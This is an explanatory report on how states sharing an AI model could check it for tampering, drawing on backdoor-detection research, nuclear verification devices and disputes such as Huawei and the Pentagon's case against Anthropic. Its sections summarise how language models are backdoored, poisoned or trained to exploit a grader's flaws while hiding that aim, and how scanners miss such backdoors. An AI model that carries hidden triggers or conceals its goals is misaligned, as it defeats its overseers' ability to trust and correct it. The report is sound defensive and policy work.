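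Microsoft's November finding that frontier AI agents can spot backdoors edited into a few neurons may be more useful here. Someone who edits the weights directly needs very little data. Reese and colleagues describe one such method that used 15 examples and often had a success rate close to 100% on models with up to 6 billion parameters. If AI agents can reliably find these edits, an insider loses one of the easiest ways to change a finished model. The finding is weaker evidence that agents can spot backdoors from poisoned training data, because those backdoors may be spread over many more weights.

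Inspectors can also monitor a model's internal activity while it runs. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* explains why this may be necessary. The secure and insecure code from its backdoored model looked very similar, and a reader needed to know about a specific kind of database attack to tell them apart. The TrojAI researchers tested probes, which are simple classifiers that read this internal activity. The probes detected an active backdoor almost perfectly (0.998) if the planted response had always come straight after the trigger in training, but the score fell to 0.865 if the response had come at a random point later in the text. Because a probe can only detect an active backdoor, it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for finding an unknown trigger beforehand.

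### A blind audit by four teams

In most of these tests, the teams knew roughly what kind of tampering to look for. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published a more open-ended exercise, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to seek high scores from the program that graded its answers, including by exploiting that program's flaws, and to hide this aim. Four teams who didn't know the aim then investigated the model.

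Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden aim. Between them, they analysed the model's internals, tricked it into revealing its behaviour and searched the data. The fourth team could only ask the model questions and failed to find the aim.

With four teams and one model, this is weak evidence about success rates. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show how much each helped. The planted aim affected many ordinary answers, so it was probably easier to notice than a backdoor with a rare trigger. Still, the result fits with the audits of secretly loyal models, where questioning alone rarely worked. A member state that could only use the joint model through a website would have difficulty checking it.

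### Natural trojans

Clean models can also look tampered with. If most of the cows in a classifier's training pictures stand on grass, it may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker could then use grass as a trigger, even though nobody planted a backdoor. Such natural trojans caused false alarms throughout TrojAI.

One clean model that classified satellite images had a very different accuracy for military facilities in pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. The researchers found this by comparing the model's errors across times, places and amounts of cloud.

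The Purdue team's Ex-Ray tries to separate natural triggers from planted ones. Suppose a scanner finds a pattern that makes a face classifier mistake Alex for Brian. If the two differ mainly in their noses and the pattern resembles Brian's nose, it is probably natural. If the pattern has nothing to do with how the two faces differ, somebody may have planted it. Adding this check improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17 to 41 percentage points or percent, depending on the test.

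This comparison is harder to make for a political question. If State A finds a phrase that makes the joint model favour E, the phrase may simply be common in E's newspapers.

### Removing a backdoor

The members might prefer to repair a suspicious model. TrojAI scored repairs with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = share of the backdoor's success removed × share of normal performance kept

If a repair cuts the trigger's success rate from 100% to 20% and the model keeps 90% of its accuracy, the repair's fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

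Some repairs of image classifiers worked well. One method corrected the model's internal activity as it ran, and left the triggers working only 7% of the time with almost no loss of accuracy. Another, called selective amnesia, retrains the model on random labels until neither its normal classification nor the backdoor works, then restores the classification by training on a small amount of clean data.

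Repairs of language models were much less successful. In a published snapshot of results on 21 models, the best fidelity was 0.52, and the triggers still worked about 66% of the time. One team reduced the trigger success rate to about 41%, but its models then scored 25% on a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, the score expected from guessing.

Reese and colleagues write that some of the vulnerability may remain even when a repair seems to work, and that no current method guarantees its complete removal. The testers could measure success rates because they had planted the triggers themselves, but members who don't know the trigger couldn't calculate the fidelity of their own repair.

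### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners may not fully solve the problem. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors are impossible to detect in any reasonable amount of time if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Their two main results cover different models and different kinds of access.

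One theorem applies to any classifier, but only if the inspector can do no more than feed it inputs and read its answers. For example, a bank might hire a company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly make the model approve any application in which some minor digits form a valid digital signature of the rest. Without the company's secret key, an inspector who has both the clean and the tampered model still can't find any input on which they differ. This backdoor can also survive further training. But the theorem does not cover inspectors who can read the weights, as members of a joint project could.

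The other result holds even if the inspector has all the weights and the training data, but it covers only a few simple kinds of model. One is random Fourier features, which transforms its inputs using randomly chosen numbers and trains only a final layer on the results. A similar result covers networks with one hidden layer of random weights. The attacker follows the training procedure honestly but replaces the random numbers with others that look random and contain a secret pattern. Changing an input slightly in a way that matches this pattern then changes the model's answer. Nobody has proved that this is possible for a frontier language model trained in the normal way.

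Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone using a classifier from an untrusted party has to accept the risk of a backdoor. This conclusion goes further than their theorems if the user can examine the weights of a more complicated model, but the theorems do rule out a scanner that works on every model.

A training record has to include the random numbers. Without them, an audit could confirm that the company used the right data and program and still miss the backdoor. The members could block this attack by generating the numbers together, just as they might choose a shared random seed. This is secure as long as at least one of them is honest.

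Poisoned data is a more limited way to hide a secret rule. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can teach a model when to misbehave only through the labels on its training examples. The model can't learn a rule that is too hard for anyone to learn from examples. If it can learn the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn it too by running the same training. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this. The backdoor's success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule improved together when the rule was simple, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

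After somebody found a batch of poisoned documents, this would help the members work out what else activates the backdoor, but it wouldn't help them find the first poisoned document. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who change the weights or the random numbers directly, and Kaneko notes that other researchers have already written a cryptographic backdoor into a model's weights.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

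*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the 2022 theorems, offers a partial solution, which is to remove backdoors without having to detect them. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

Their simplest example is a program that adds two numbers and keeps the last two digits. Suppose someone has tampered with it so that it gives the wrong answer for 27 + 45. The user can avoid asking that question by picking a random number, say 60:

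1. Ask for 27 + 60. The answer is 87.
2. Ask for 45 − 60. The answer is −15, which becomes 85 when the program counts in hundreds.
3. Ask for 87 + 85. The answer is 172, and the last two digits are 72.

That is the correct answer to 27 + 45. If the program is wrong on a random 15% of questions, all three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). The user can repeat this with other random numbers and take the most common result. The attacker can't prepare for it, because the program only gets random questions.

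Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods work for machine learning models when the correct answers nearly follow certain simple rules, such as straight-line relationships, polynomials and some decisions that depend on only a few yes-or-no facts. The methods require no assumptions about the suspect model beyond what the user can check, such as its average accuracy.

Most requests to a joint model would not have this structure. For example, nobody knows how to split a request for a briefing on a border dispute into random requests whose answers can be combined into the right briefing. The paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real systems.

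### What a clean result is worth

Suppose State A thinks there is a 10% chance that the joint model has a backdoor. It runs a scanner that wrongly flags 10% of clean models, and the scanner finds nothing. If p is the original chance, m the share of backdoors that the scanner misses and f its false-alarm rate, the new chance is:

p × m ÷ (p × m + (1 − p) × (1 − f))

| Share of backdoors the scanner catches | Chance of a backdoor after a clean result |
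|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 10% |

In the bottom row, the scanner flags tampered models no more often than clean ones, so A learns nothing from the test. The top row may be realistic for backdoors like those in TrojAI's better rounds. The bottom row may be closer for a backdoor planted by an insider who has studied the scanner, and nobody has measured this on a frontier model. An alarm isn't conclusive either. Even if the scanner catches 90% of backdoors, A should put the chance that the model has one at only 50% after an alarm.

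Earlier checkpoints would improve the search. TrojAI's testers found that tampering was much easier to spot when they could subtract the weights of a clean starting model and examine what had changed. The members could compare the checkpoint from before post-training with the released model. This should work best for late edits and small amounts of extra training. If the poison was in the pre-training data, the backdoor may be in both checkpoints, and the comparison could miss it.

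Checkpoints are also useful once somebody finds a suspicious phrase. Suppose the members of the five-state project saved one every 1,000 steps of the 200,000-step training run. If the phrase's effect lasted after the model learned it, they could find the interval in which it first appeared by testing about eight of the 200 checkpoints. That interval would cover 50 billion tokens, or 0.5% of the data, and they could check the provenance record to see who supplied that data. They might find a few hundred strange documents from one archive, or only ordinary newspapers.

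A verified training record also makes a clean search result more informative, because it makes some attacks unlikely. If replays match and the members chose the random numbers together, an insider probably didn't swap the weights, edit them during training or hide a pattern in the randomness. The members could then concentrate on the approved data and code. They would still have no good way to rule out a backdoor that came from that data and has a trigger nobody thought to try. Banerjee and Aarne assume that nobody may ever be certain the model is clean, so they suggest also monitoring it in use and blocking harmful actions.

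## Equipment that distrustful states have built to trust together

Replays, hash checks and scanners all run on somebody's machines. If State E hosts the machine that checks the joint model, E could rig it to report that everything matches. If State A brings its own machine instead, E may worry that it copies E's confidential files. Nuclear weapons inspectors have faced almost the same problem since around 1990, and several governments have built devices meant to satisfy both sides.

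### The host, the inspector and the machine between them

Suppose two states agree to dismantle some of their nuclear warheads. An inspector from one state has to confirm that the other state's sealed container holds a warhead and not a dummy. Warheads give off gamma rays and neutrons, which a detector can measure through the container. But the full measurement would reveal a lot about the weapon's design, which nuclear states guard closely.

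The usual solution is an information barrier, a shielded set of electronics that takes the full measurement and shows only a green or red light. The host must be sure that nothing else gets out, while the inspector needs to know that the light depends on the measurement. A host that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room could make the light green every time, as Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) explains.

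Either side could reassure itself by building the device and keeping it until the measurement, but they can't both do this. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) sum up the conflict as "Who gets it last?" in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*.

### Three questions about plutonium

In 1996 the US, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material around the world, began the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted the agency to check plutonium from weapons without learning how the weapons worked. Arms Control Association's *The Trilateral Initiative* recounts that they first looked for a measurement that would be safe to show in full, but found none. They settled for checking a few agreed properties behind an information barrier.

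Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, list three questions that the device would answer with yes or no:

- Does the container hold plutonium?
- Is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, as it is in plutonium made for weapons?
- Is there more plutonium than an agreed threshold?

The specification left few places to hide anything. It banned hard drives, required the software to be on chips that nobody could rewrite, and allowed secret data only in memory that goes blank without power. A separate "watchdog" would cut the power if anyone broke into the system during a secret measurement.

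Inspectors could test the device on non-secret plutonium in an open mode that showed all the data. However, a rigged device might work properly in open mode and cheat in secure mode, much as a backdoored model passes tests that don't contain its trigger. To make this harder, the engineers used two computers and sent the signal that an item was secret only to the control computer, as Thron, MacArthur and colleagues describe in *AVNG Authentication Features*. Data could flow from the measuring computer to the control computer but not back, so the measuring computer never received that signal. This removed the easiest trigger, though a rigged measuring computer might still have recognised a weapon from its radiation.

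The initiative ended in 2002, but Russian and American laboratories continued the work. Russian engineers built the device at a weapons laboratory in Sarov and demonstrated it there in June 2009. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues report in *AVNG System Demonstration* that the American observers stayed in a conference room outside the secure area. They followed the measurements by telephone each morning and watched a video of them in the afternoon.

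The observers needed to know that the video wasn't an old recording. Each morning they gave the Russians an object that nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's video. They also phoned the operators and asked them to smile and wave at the camera, and once chose which plutonium sample the operators would measure next.

The device showed the correct lights for every sample, including a decoy that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. It also shut down when the operators opened a door during a secret measurement. These results are good evidence that the device worked as designed that week. Although the observers knew the design well, they saw the device only on video, so the results can't rule out a hidden switch. Thron and colleagues accept that checks like these generally can't give complete certainty.

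Secrecy also made ordinary faults harder to fix. Langner and colleagues recount that the engineers who built two earlier prototypes in the US spent a lot of time on intermittent problems that occurred only in secure mode, when they had no diagnostic information. They suggest sending error codes to a private display for the host over a one-way link, so that the host can't use the link to tamper with the device.

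### A box designed by Britain and Norway

Britain and Norway started their own project in 2007. Their 2015 paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, describes it as the first attempt by a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them to work together on such research. Their information barrier is a small battery-powered box made from standard electronic parts. It checks only the ratio of the two kinds of plutonium.

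They wrote the software in two languages to find out which version would be easier for the other side to check. One version is in Ada, an ordinary programming language that needs a compiler. The other is in assembly language, which is much closer to the processor's own instructions and needs only a simple translator. The assembly version leaves less room for tampering hidden in a compiler, but it is harder for people to read.

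The partners also practised inspections, sometimes with their roles reversed. In June 2009 Norway played the nuclear power and Britain the inspector at a mock-up dismantlement site. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) reports that they tried out two prototypes in the field there for the first time.

An exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment in December 2010 went less smoothly. The British team, playing the host, withheld the building plans and wouldn't discuss how the container was made. The Norwegian inspectors left without fully understanding the site. They also couldn't work out whether the host might fool the detector from outside, so they never settled on a way to use it. State A could have the same trouble with a sound checking machine if it didn't know what else E had connected to the machine.

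In 2012 the partners tested the box at Dounreay in Scotland on samples containing hundreds of grams of plutonium, and then improved its accuracy. In 2015, after eight years, they still called it a research tool and expected difficulties using it for real inspections.

Norway and the United Kingdom distinguish trust, which is about a partner's intentions, from confidence, which rests on evidence. Two states may trust each other very little and still be confident that they would notice cheating. A joint project could work on the same basis.

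### A processor too old to be rigged

Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, argue that almost thirty years of research had produced no device that both sides could accept, mainly because nobody could trust the electronics. Most earlier devices used fairly complicated hardware or software, and one ran a version of Windows XP.

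They built theirs around an Apple IIe home computer with a 6502 processor, both made in the early 1980s. The 6502 has 4,237 transistors, while modern processors have billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a copy from individual transistors. Kütt told Princeton Engineering that scientists "can literally check every transistor in the circuit".

The chip's age is an even better reason to trust it. To rig it, someone in the 1970s would have had to foresee that it would be used to inspect warheads, and plant a flaw that worked with software that didn't exist yet. The flaw would also have had to go unnoticed ever since, in one of the most closely studied chips in the world.

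The device compares an item's gamma rays with those of a trusted reference item. It counts the rays in 12 ranges of energy. If T is the reference count in a range and M is the new count, the difference between the two items is:

χ² = sum of (M − T)² ÷ T over all the ranges

In a simplified example with three ranges, the reference counts are 100, 50 and 25. A genuine item might give 104, 48 and 25, for a score of 0.16 + 0.08 + 0 = 0.24. A fake that gives 100, 80 and 25 scores 30² ÷ 50 = 18. The two sides agree beforehand on the highest score that gets a green light.

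Kütt and Glaser measured a cobalt source 150 times, then added a weak caesium source and measured the two together another 150 times. Each measurement took two or three minutes, and the scores clearly separated the two sets. These were small laboratory sources, though, and Kütt and Glaser haven't tested the device on a warhead.

The age argument doesn't cover the whole machine, because Kütt and Glaser designed two new circuit cards for it, one to power the detector and one to turn its signals into numbers. A host could also put a newly made chip in an old case. Kütt and Glaser planned to look for ways to confirm a chip's age, or to compare its circuit with the original under an X-ray microscope.

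### One to use and one to take apart

The host won't hand over a device that has measured a real warhead, because it may still contain secrets. The inspector therefore can't take that device apart afterwards to see whether somebody rigged it. MacArthur and colleagues get around this with identical copies:

1. Both sides design the device together.
2. The host checks several copies to make sure they can't leak secrets.
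3. The inspector picks one copy at random to use and another to take home. Any others become spares under joint seal.
4. The inspector's experts take the second copy apart and compare it with the design.
5. Both sides test the first copy and then use it for the inspection.

Suppose the host has rigged one of ten copies, and the inspector's experts would recognise the rigging if they saw it. There is a 10% chance that the experts take the rigged copy apart, a 10% chance that the inspector uses it, and an 80% chance that it ends up among the spares. Taking five copies apart would raise the chance of catching it to 50%, but the chance that the inspector uses it would still be 10%.

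The host could also rig more than one copy. If it rigs r of the ten and the inspector takes one apart, the chance of catching the host is r/10. The chance that the inspector uses a rigged copy and takes apart a clean one is r/10 × (10 − r)/9.

| Rigged copies | Inspector catches the host | Inspector unknowingly uses a rigged copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 50% | 28% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% |
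| 10 | 100% | 0% |

The host has at most a 28% chance of success, and to get that it has to accept a 50% chance of exposure. These odds would probably deter most governments, at least if exposure had serious consequences.

MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues warn in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* that the inspector must still examine the equipment after a random choice, but can do so in its own laboratory, where there is more time. Both copies must also stay unchanged after the choice, which is hard to guarantee when one is deep inside the host's territory. They recommend building the device from small modules that are cheap to copy and easy to carry home.

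### A small data centre that every side trusts

The closest proposal for AI is in Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), which considers how governments such as those of the US and China could check each other's AI projects. Each developer would keep a detailed record of its training, and a mutually trusted data centre would re-run small parts of it. Ideally, the centre would report only whether the results match, like an information barrier's green or red light.

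Scher and Thiergart mostly worry about leaks of weights and code. Members of a joint project already partly own the weights, so they would worry more that someone had rigged the centre to report a match.

A processor like the 6502 is hopelessly slow for this. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for every token. For a joint model with a trillion parameters and 50 million tokens per step, one step takes:

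6 × 10¹² × 5 × 10⁷ = 3 × 10²⁰ calculations

Even if a 6502 processor performed one of these operations at every tick of its one-megahertz clock, it would need almost 10 million years to finish. It could compare two hashes and switch on a light, but a faster machine would have to calculate the hashes, and somebody could tamper with that machine.

The centre therefore needs modern AI chips, and Scher and Thiergart think governments would struggle to gain mutual confidence in existing ones. They estimate that a trusted centre would take one to six years of research and development, and might need new chips. In the meantime, governments could limit how much information leaves the building and staff it with people who have little outside contact. These measures would help prevent leaks but wouldn't reveal a rigged chip.

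Only the checking equipment has to meet this standard, so the project could still train on ordinary chips. Scher and Thiergart make a similar argument about a different device, a small secure processor that sits next to each AI chip and monitors it, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They expect designing one processor everyone trusts to be much easier than redesigning all the AI chips, and they estimate that one version could be ready for existing chips after less than two years of design and testing.

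Equipment used for checking can also be slow. Suppose the five states design a chip together, publish the design and have it made in an older factory that all of them can watch. The chip would probably be much slower than any of the project's 100,000 commercial accelerators. The table shows what 1,000 such chips could do during a 100-day training run of 200,000 steps if somebody had altered 1,000 of those steps.

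| Speed compared with the project's accelerators | Steps replayed | Chance of catching an altered step |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2,000 | 99.996% |
| A tenth | 200 | 63% |
| A hundredth | 20 | 10% |

Random checks are almost useless on chips that run at a hundredth of the speed. But the centre could still settle a dispute by replaying the first step at which two states' records differ, which would take the slow chips five days. They would have to reproduce the original chips' rounding exactly, which engineers have so far managed only for much smaller models or for parts of the computation.

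Without a chip that everyone trusts, the members may still be able to check the same steps by replaying them on chips from two rival suppliers and comparing the results, much as diverse double-compiling checks one compiler with another.

Taking a chip apart destroys it, so inspectors would do this only to a random sample and leave the rest for use. If the centre bought 1,300 chips and somebody had rigged 1% of them, a sample of 300 would have about a 97% chance of including a rigged one. Recognising it would be the main difficulty, because a hidden circuit may take up a tiny part of the chip and nobody can check billions of transistors as thoroughly as Kütt's 4,237.

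Joint design is also slow. The Trilateral Initiative's partners held 98 joint events in six years, according to the conference paper *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014). Their technical experts started work in December 1997, and the demonstration in Sarov took place more than 11 years later. An AI project with more money and urgency could presumably move faster, but it would need five or nine governments to agree on a design, rather than two or three.

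Working together on the equipment gives insiders another opportunity to tamper. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn that a rival could plant backdoors in jointly developed infrastructure, but they still consider verification research one of the more suitable areas for cooperation between rivals.

The Open Skies Treaty uses a simpler arrangement. It lets its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. The country being overflown may inspect the aircraft before the flight to make sure it carries only the agreed sensors, or supply its own aircraft instead. Similarly, the states could let E inspect a checking machine that A had built, instead of designing a new one together. This would save years, but E would need experts good enough to find whatever A might have hidden in it.

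If Scher and Thiergart's estimates are about right, a project has to start developing its checking equipment well before it trains any important model. EFAI, the European laboratory due to open in 2027, would probably have to train its first models without a trusted centre.

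## When suspicion cannot be proved or dispelled

Even if all members trust the checking equipment, they may disagree about what its results mean, because how much a test result should change someone's mind depends partly on what they believed before the test.

### One alarm, two conclusions

Suppose a scanner flags 90% of tampered models and 10% of clean ones, and it flags the joint model. State B gets on well with State E and had put the chance of tampering at 1%. State A, which has the border dispute with E, had put it at 20%. The easiest way to update these figures is to use odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

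new odds = old odds × 90% ÷ 10% = old odds × 9

B's odds go from 1:99 to 9:99, a chance of about 8%. A's go from 20:80 to 180:80, or about 69%. Both states have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but the test has widened the gap between them from 19 percentage points to 61. B still thinks the model is probably clean, while A now thinks somebody has probably tampered with it.

| Results so far | State B | State A |
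|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 1% | 20% |
| One clean result | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| One alarm | 8% | 69% |
| Two independent alarms | 45% | 95% |
| Three independent alarms | 88% | 99.5% |

More evidence would eventually lead A and B to agree, but only if it is independent. Repeated scans may not be, because a natural trojan that set off the scanner once will probably do so every time, and it may set off similar scanners too.

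E may also dispute the 10% false-alarm rate, since nobody has measured it on a frontier model. If the scanner flags half of all clean models, an alarm multiplies the odds by only 1.8, and A's estimate should be 31%. If E is innocent, it may wonder whether A is being honest about its suspicions.

### A hole in a spacecraft

At the end of August 2018, the air pressure in the International Space Station dropped slightly. The crew traced the leak to a two-millimetre hole in Soyuz MS-09, a Russian spacecraft docked there, and sealed it. Fortune (2018) reports that the crew first suspected a tiny meteorite. Dmitry Rogozin, the head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, then said that somebody had drilled the hole with a "wavering hand" after several attempts, and did not rule out sabotage.

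According to Scientific American's *Space Station Leak May Have Been Caused by Human Error*, Rogozin at first tentatively blamed a mistake made on the ground before launch. But that autumn, some media outlets suggested that the American astronaut Serena Auñón-Chancellor had drilled the hole to get home early.

Russia led the inquiry and NASA supported it. In December, two cosmonauts cut through the spacecraft's insulation during a spacewalk to examine the hole from outside. The hole was in a section that a Soyuz discards before landing, so most of the physical evidence burned up when the crew returned to Earth later that month. In 2019 Rogozin said that Roscosmos knew what had happened but would not disclose it.

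In August 2021 the Russian news agency TASS revived the accusation. Gizmodo Australia reports that TASS's anonymous source claimed Auñón-Chancellor had developed a blood clot in orbit, which could have left the astronaut mentally unstable. Asia Times notes that the source gave no evidence. Kathy Lueders, NASA's head of human spaceflight, did not find the accusation credible, according to *Russian space officials try to blame NASA astronaut for Soyuz air leak*.

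The cooperation survived all of this. In 2018 NASA had little choice, because the Soyuz had been the only way to get crews to and from the station since 2011, as SpacePolicyOnline's *Rogozin Wants to Know Who Made the Hole in Soyuz MS-09* explains. The partnership continued after the American company SpaceX began carrying astronauts in 2020, and the two agencies started swapping seats on each other's spacecraft in 2022, months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Each side still needed the other, because the Russian part of the station did much of the work of keeping it in orbit and the American part supplied most of the power.

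### Two ciphers from the NSA

In 2013 the NSA published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for cheap devices with little computing power. The US proposed them to ISO the following year. Many of the other delegates were suspicious, largely because they no longer trusted NSA designs after Dual EC and the Snowden documents. *ISO Rejects NSA Encryption Algorithms* (Schneier, 2017) quotes a Reuters report that more than a dozen of the experts involved feared a backdoor.

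Nobody found a backdoor in the ciphers. Cryptographers published dozens of analyses and broke only shortened versions. The NSA attested that it knew of no technique that would let it or anyone else exploit them. In *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO* (2018), Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer who has often criticised the agency, also doubted that the ciphers contained backdoors.

As a concession, the NSA withdrew all but the strongest versions. But delegates also complained that it "refused to provide the standard level of technical information", according to Tech Monitor. In April 2018, after three and a half years of deliberation, ISO rejected both ciphers.

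Cooperation continued after suspicion ended the proposal. The US remained in ISO, and another ISO committee approved the same ciphers for radio tags later that year. The first committee lost little by rejecting them, because it had already standardised other ciphers for small devices.

### Ten years of reading Huawei's code

Britain put far more effort into checking a supplier it distrusted. In 2010 the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to examine the source code of the Chinese company's equipment for British telephone networks. Huawei owned the centre, but a board led by British officials oversaw it from 2014. Ernst & Young later audited the centre and found no major concern about its independence from Huawei's headquarters, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*.

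The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) concluded that the centre had done enough to ensure that any risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". But for 2017-18 the board could give "only limited assurance", and it reached much the same conclusion in its next two reports.

The board had blamed the defects on bad engineering. Li and Soo, of the *South China Morning Post*, report that in 2019 it ruled out Chinese state interference as the cause. The centre also struggled to show that the code it had read matched the programs in Huawei's equipment, because Huawei's builds weren't reliably repeatable. After years of reading the source code, Britain was less confident in the equipment than before but still had no evidence of sabotage. The sloppy code was a good reason to worry whether or not anyone had planted flaws in it, because an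 attacker can exploit accidental flaws just as easily.

In January 2020 Britain decided to limit Huawei to 35% of the less sensitive parts of its 5G networks. In July it banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered operators to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The government said new American sanctions would force Huawei to redesign its products around different chips, and it didn't think it could assure the security of the redesigned products. Nokia and Ericsson sold alternatives, but the government expected the change to cost up to 2 billion pounds and delay 5G by two to three years.

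### China's questions to Nvidia

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator published no test results. It referred to calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips and said that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature.

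Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches. Chinese authorities nevertheless discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in August Nvidia reportedly told some suppliers to stop work on it.

The suspicion had some basis, because American politicians were openly proposing to put tracking into chips. But China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so it would have had a reason to discourage them from buying the H20 even if it had believed Nvidia completely.

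### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in the US is closer to the case of a joint model, because it included claims that the supplier of a frontier model might secretly change it. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk.

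In a memorandum written three days later, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Claude could contain "hidden biases or backdoors" and that Anthropic could disable or alter it during military operations. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the government's record to explain how Anthropic could do this. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access, change or shut down a model after delivering it. Every update was a new model, which the Pentagon and its contractors could test before use.

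The government later changed its argument. On 17 March, Michael still warned that Anthropic might interfere during an operation, but in the next statement, a week later, Michael discussed only the risk from updates. Government lawyers then described the threat as "model poisoning" in a future version.

This was a better technical argument, since experiments have repeatedly shown that ordinary tests can miss a backdoor. But it applies to every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer suggested the main issue was trust. The Pentagon had no alarm to raise its odds, as in the earlier arithmetic, so its conclusion rested on how much it already distrusted Anthropic.

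The courts disagreed about whether that was enough. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin struck down a designation under one law. She found no articulable basis to suspect covert sabotage and concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September, an appeals court upheld, 2-1, a parallel designation under a broader law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge thought the law covered only deceptive acts, not restrictions that a company enforces openly.

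Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

The working relationship didn't end completely. The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, but Lin's order cites April news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos, Anthropic's new model with strong cybersecurity skills.

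### Why some cooperation survived

| Case | Alternatives | Inquiry | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soyuz | None for crew transport in 2018 | Russia led it and published no findings | Cooperation continued |
| Simon and Speck | Other ciphers | Public analysis, but the NSA withheld some information | ISO rejected the ciphers and kept working with the US |
| Huawei | Nokia and Ericsson, at a cost | Ten years of code review | Britain ordered the removal of its 5G equipment |
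| Nvidia's H20 | Weaker Chinese chips | No public test | China discouraged purchases |
| Anthropic | Other American models | No test of the alleged tampering | The Pentagon ordered Claude's removal, but the NSA reportedly used Mythos |

The availability of alternatives best explains these outcomes. It may also explain why the Pentagon would remove Claude while one of its agencies used Mythos. The same supplier made both, but Mythos was harder to replace.

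Dependence on a partner can hold a partnership together for now, but it can also give the weaker side a strong reason to look for a way out. For example, many Chinese AI developers relied on Nvidia, and their government saw this as a reason to move them to other chips.

Prior distrust was probably present in all five cases, so it can't explain why they ended differently. A thorough inquiry didn't guarantee that an arrangement would survive. Britain's inquiry was by far the most thorough, but its arrangement with Huawei ended, while the Soyuz partnership survived one of the least open inquiries. An inquiry may still delay a break. Australia, which had no evaluation centre, effectively banned Huawei from its 5G networks in 2018, two years before Britain did.

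Five well-known cases are weak evidence, and most involve a buyer and a supplier rather than partners who built something together. Still, they suggest suspicion alone might not break up a joint project. Members without another frontier model would probably stay and use the joint one more cautiously. Under Forethought's plan, the US would find it easiest to leave because its own companies build the best models, and the smaller founders would find it hardest.

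### False accusations

State A could benefit from accusing State E even if it knew E was innocent. The accusation might get E's staff removed from work on the data filters, give A an excuse to leave the project, or distract the others from A's own tampering. A wouldn't have to prove anything, because E would have no way to clear itself.

The 2021 story about Auñón-Chancellor may have been an accusation of this kind. TASS published it two weeks after a newly docked Russian module accidentally fired its thrusters and turned the space station around, an accident that drew a lot of criticism in the American press. The timing suggests an attempt to change the subject, though the anonymous source may have believed the story. The Pentagon's sincerity is just as hard to judge. Lin called its reasons apparently pretextual, while the appeals court found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic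 refused an essential contract term.

An accuser can also get an alarm by running many tests and reporting only the worst result. If A ran 20 independent scanners that each wrongly flag 10% of clean models, the chance of at least one false alarm would be:

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

The project can prevent this by having members register each test before running it and report every result. A could still search privately, but the others should give an unregistered result much less weight until someone repeats the test on terms they all accept.

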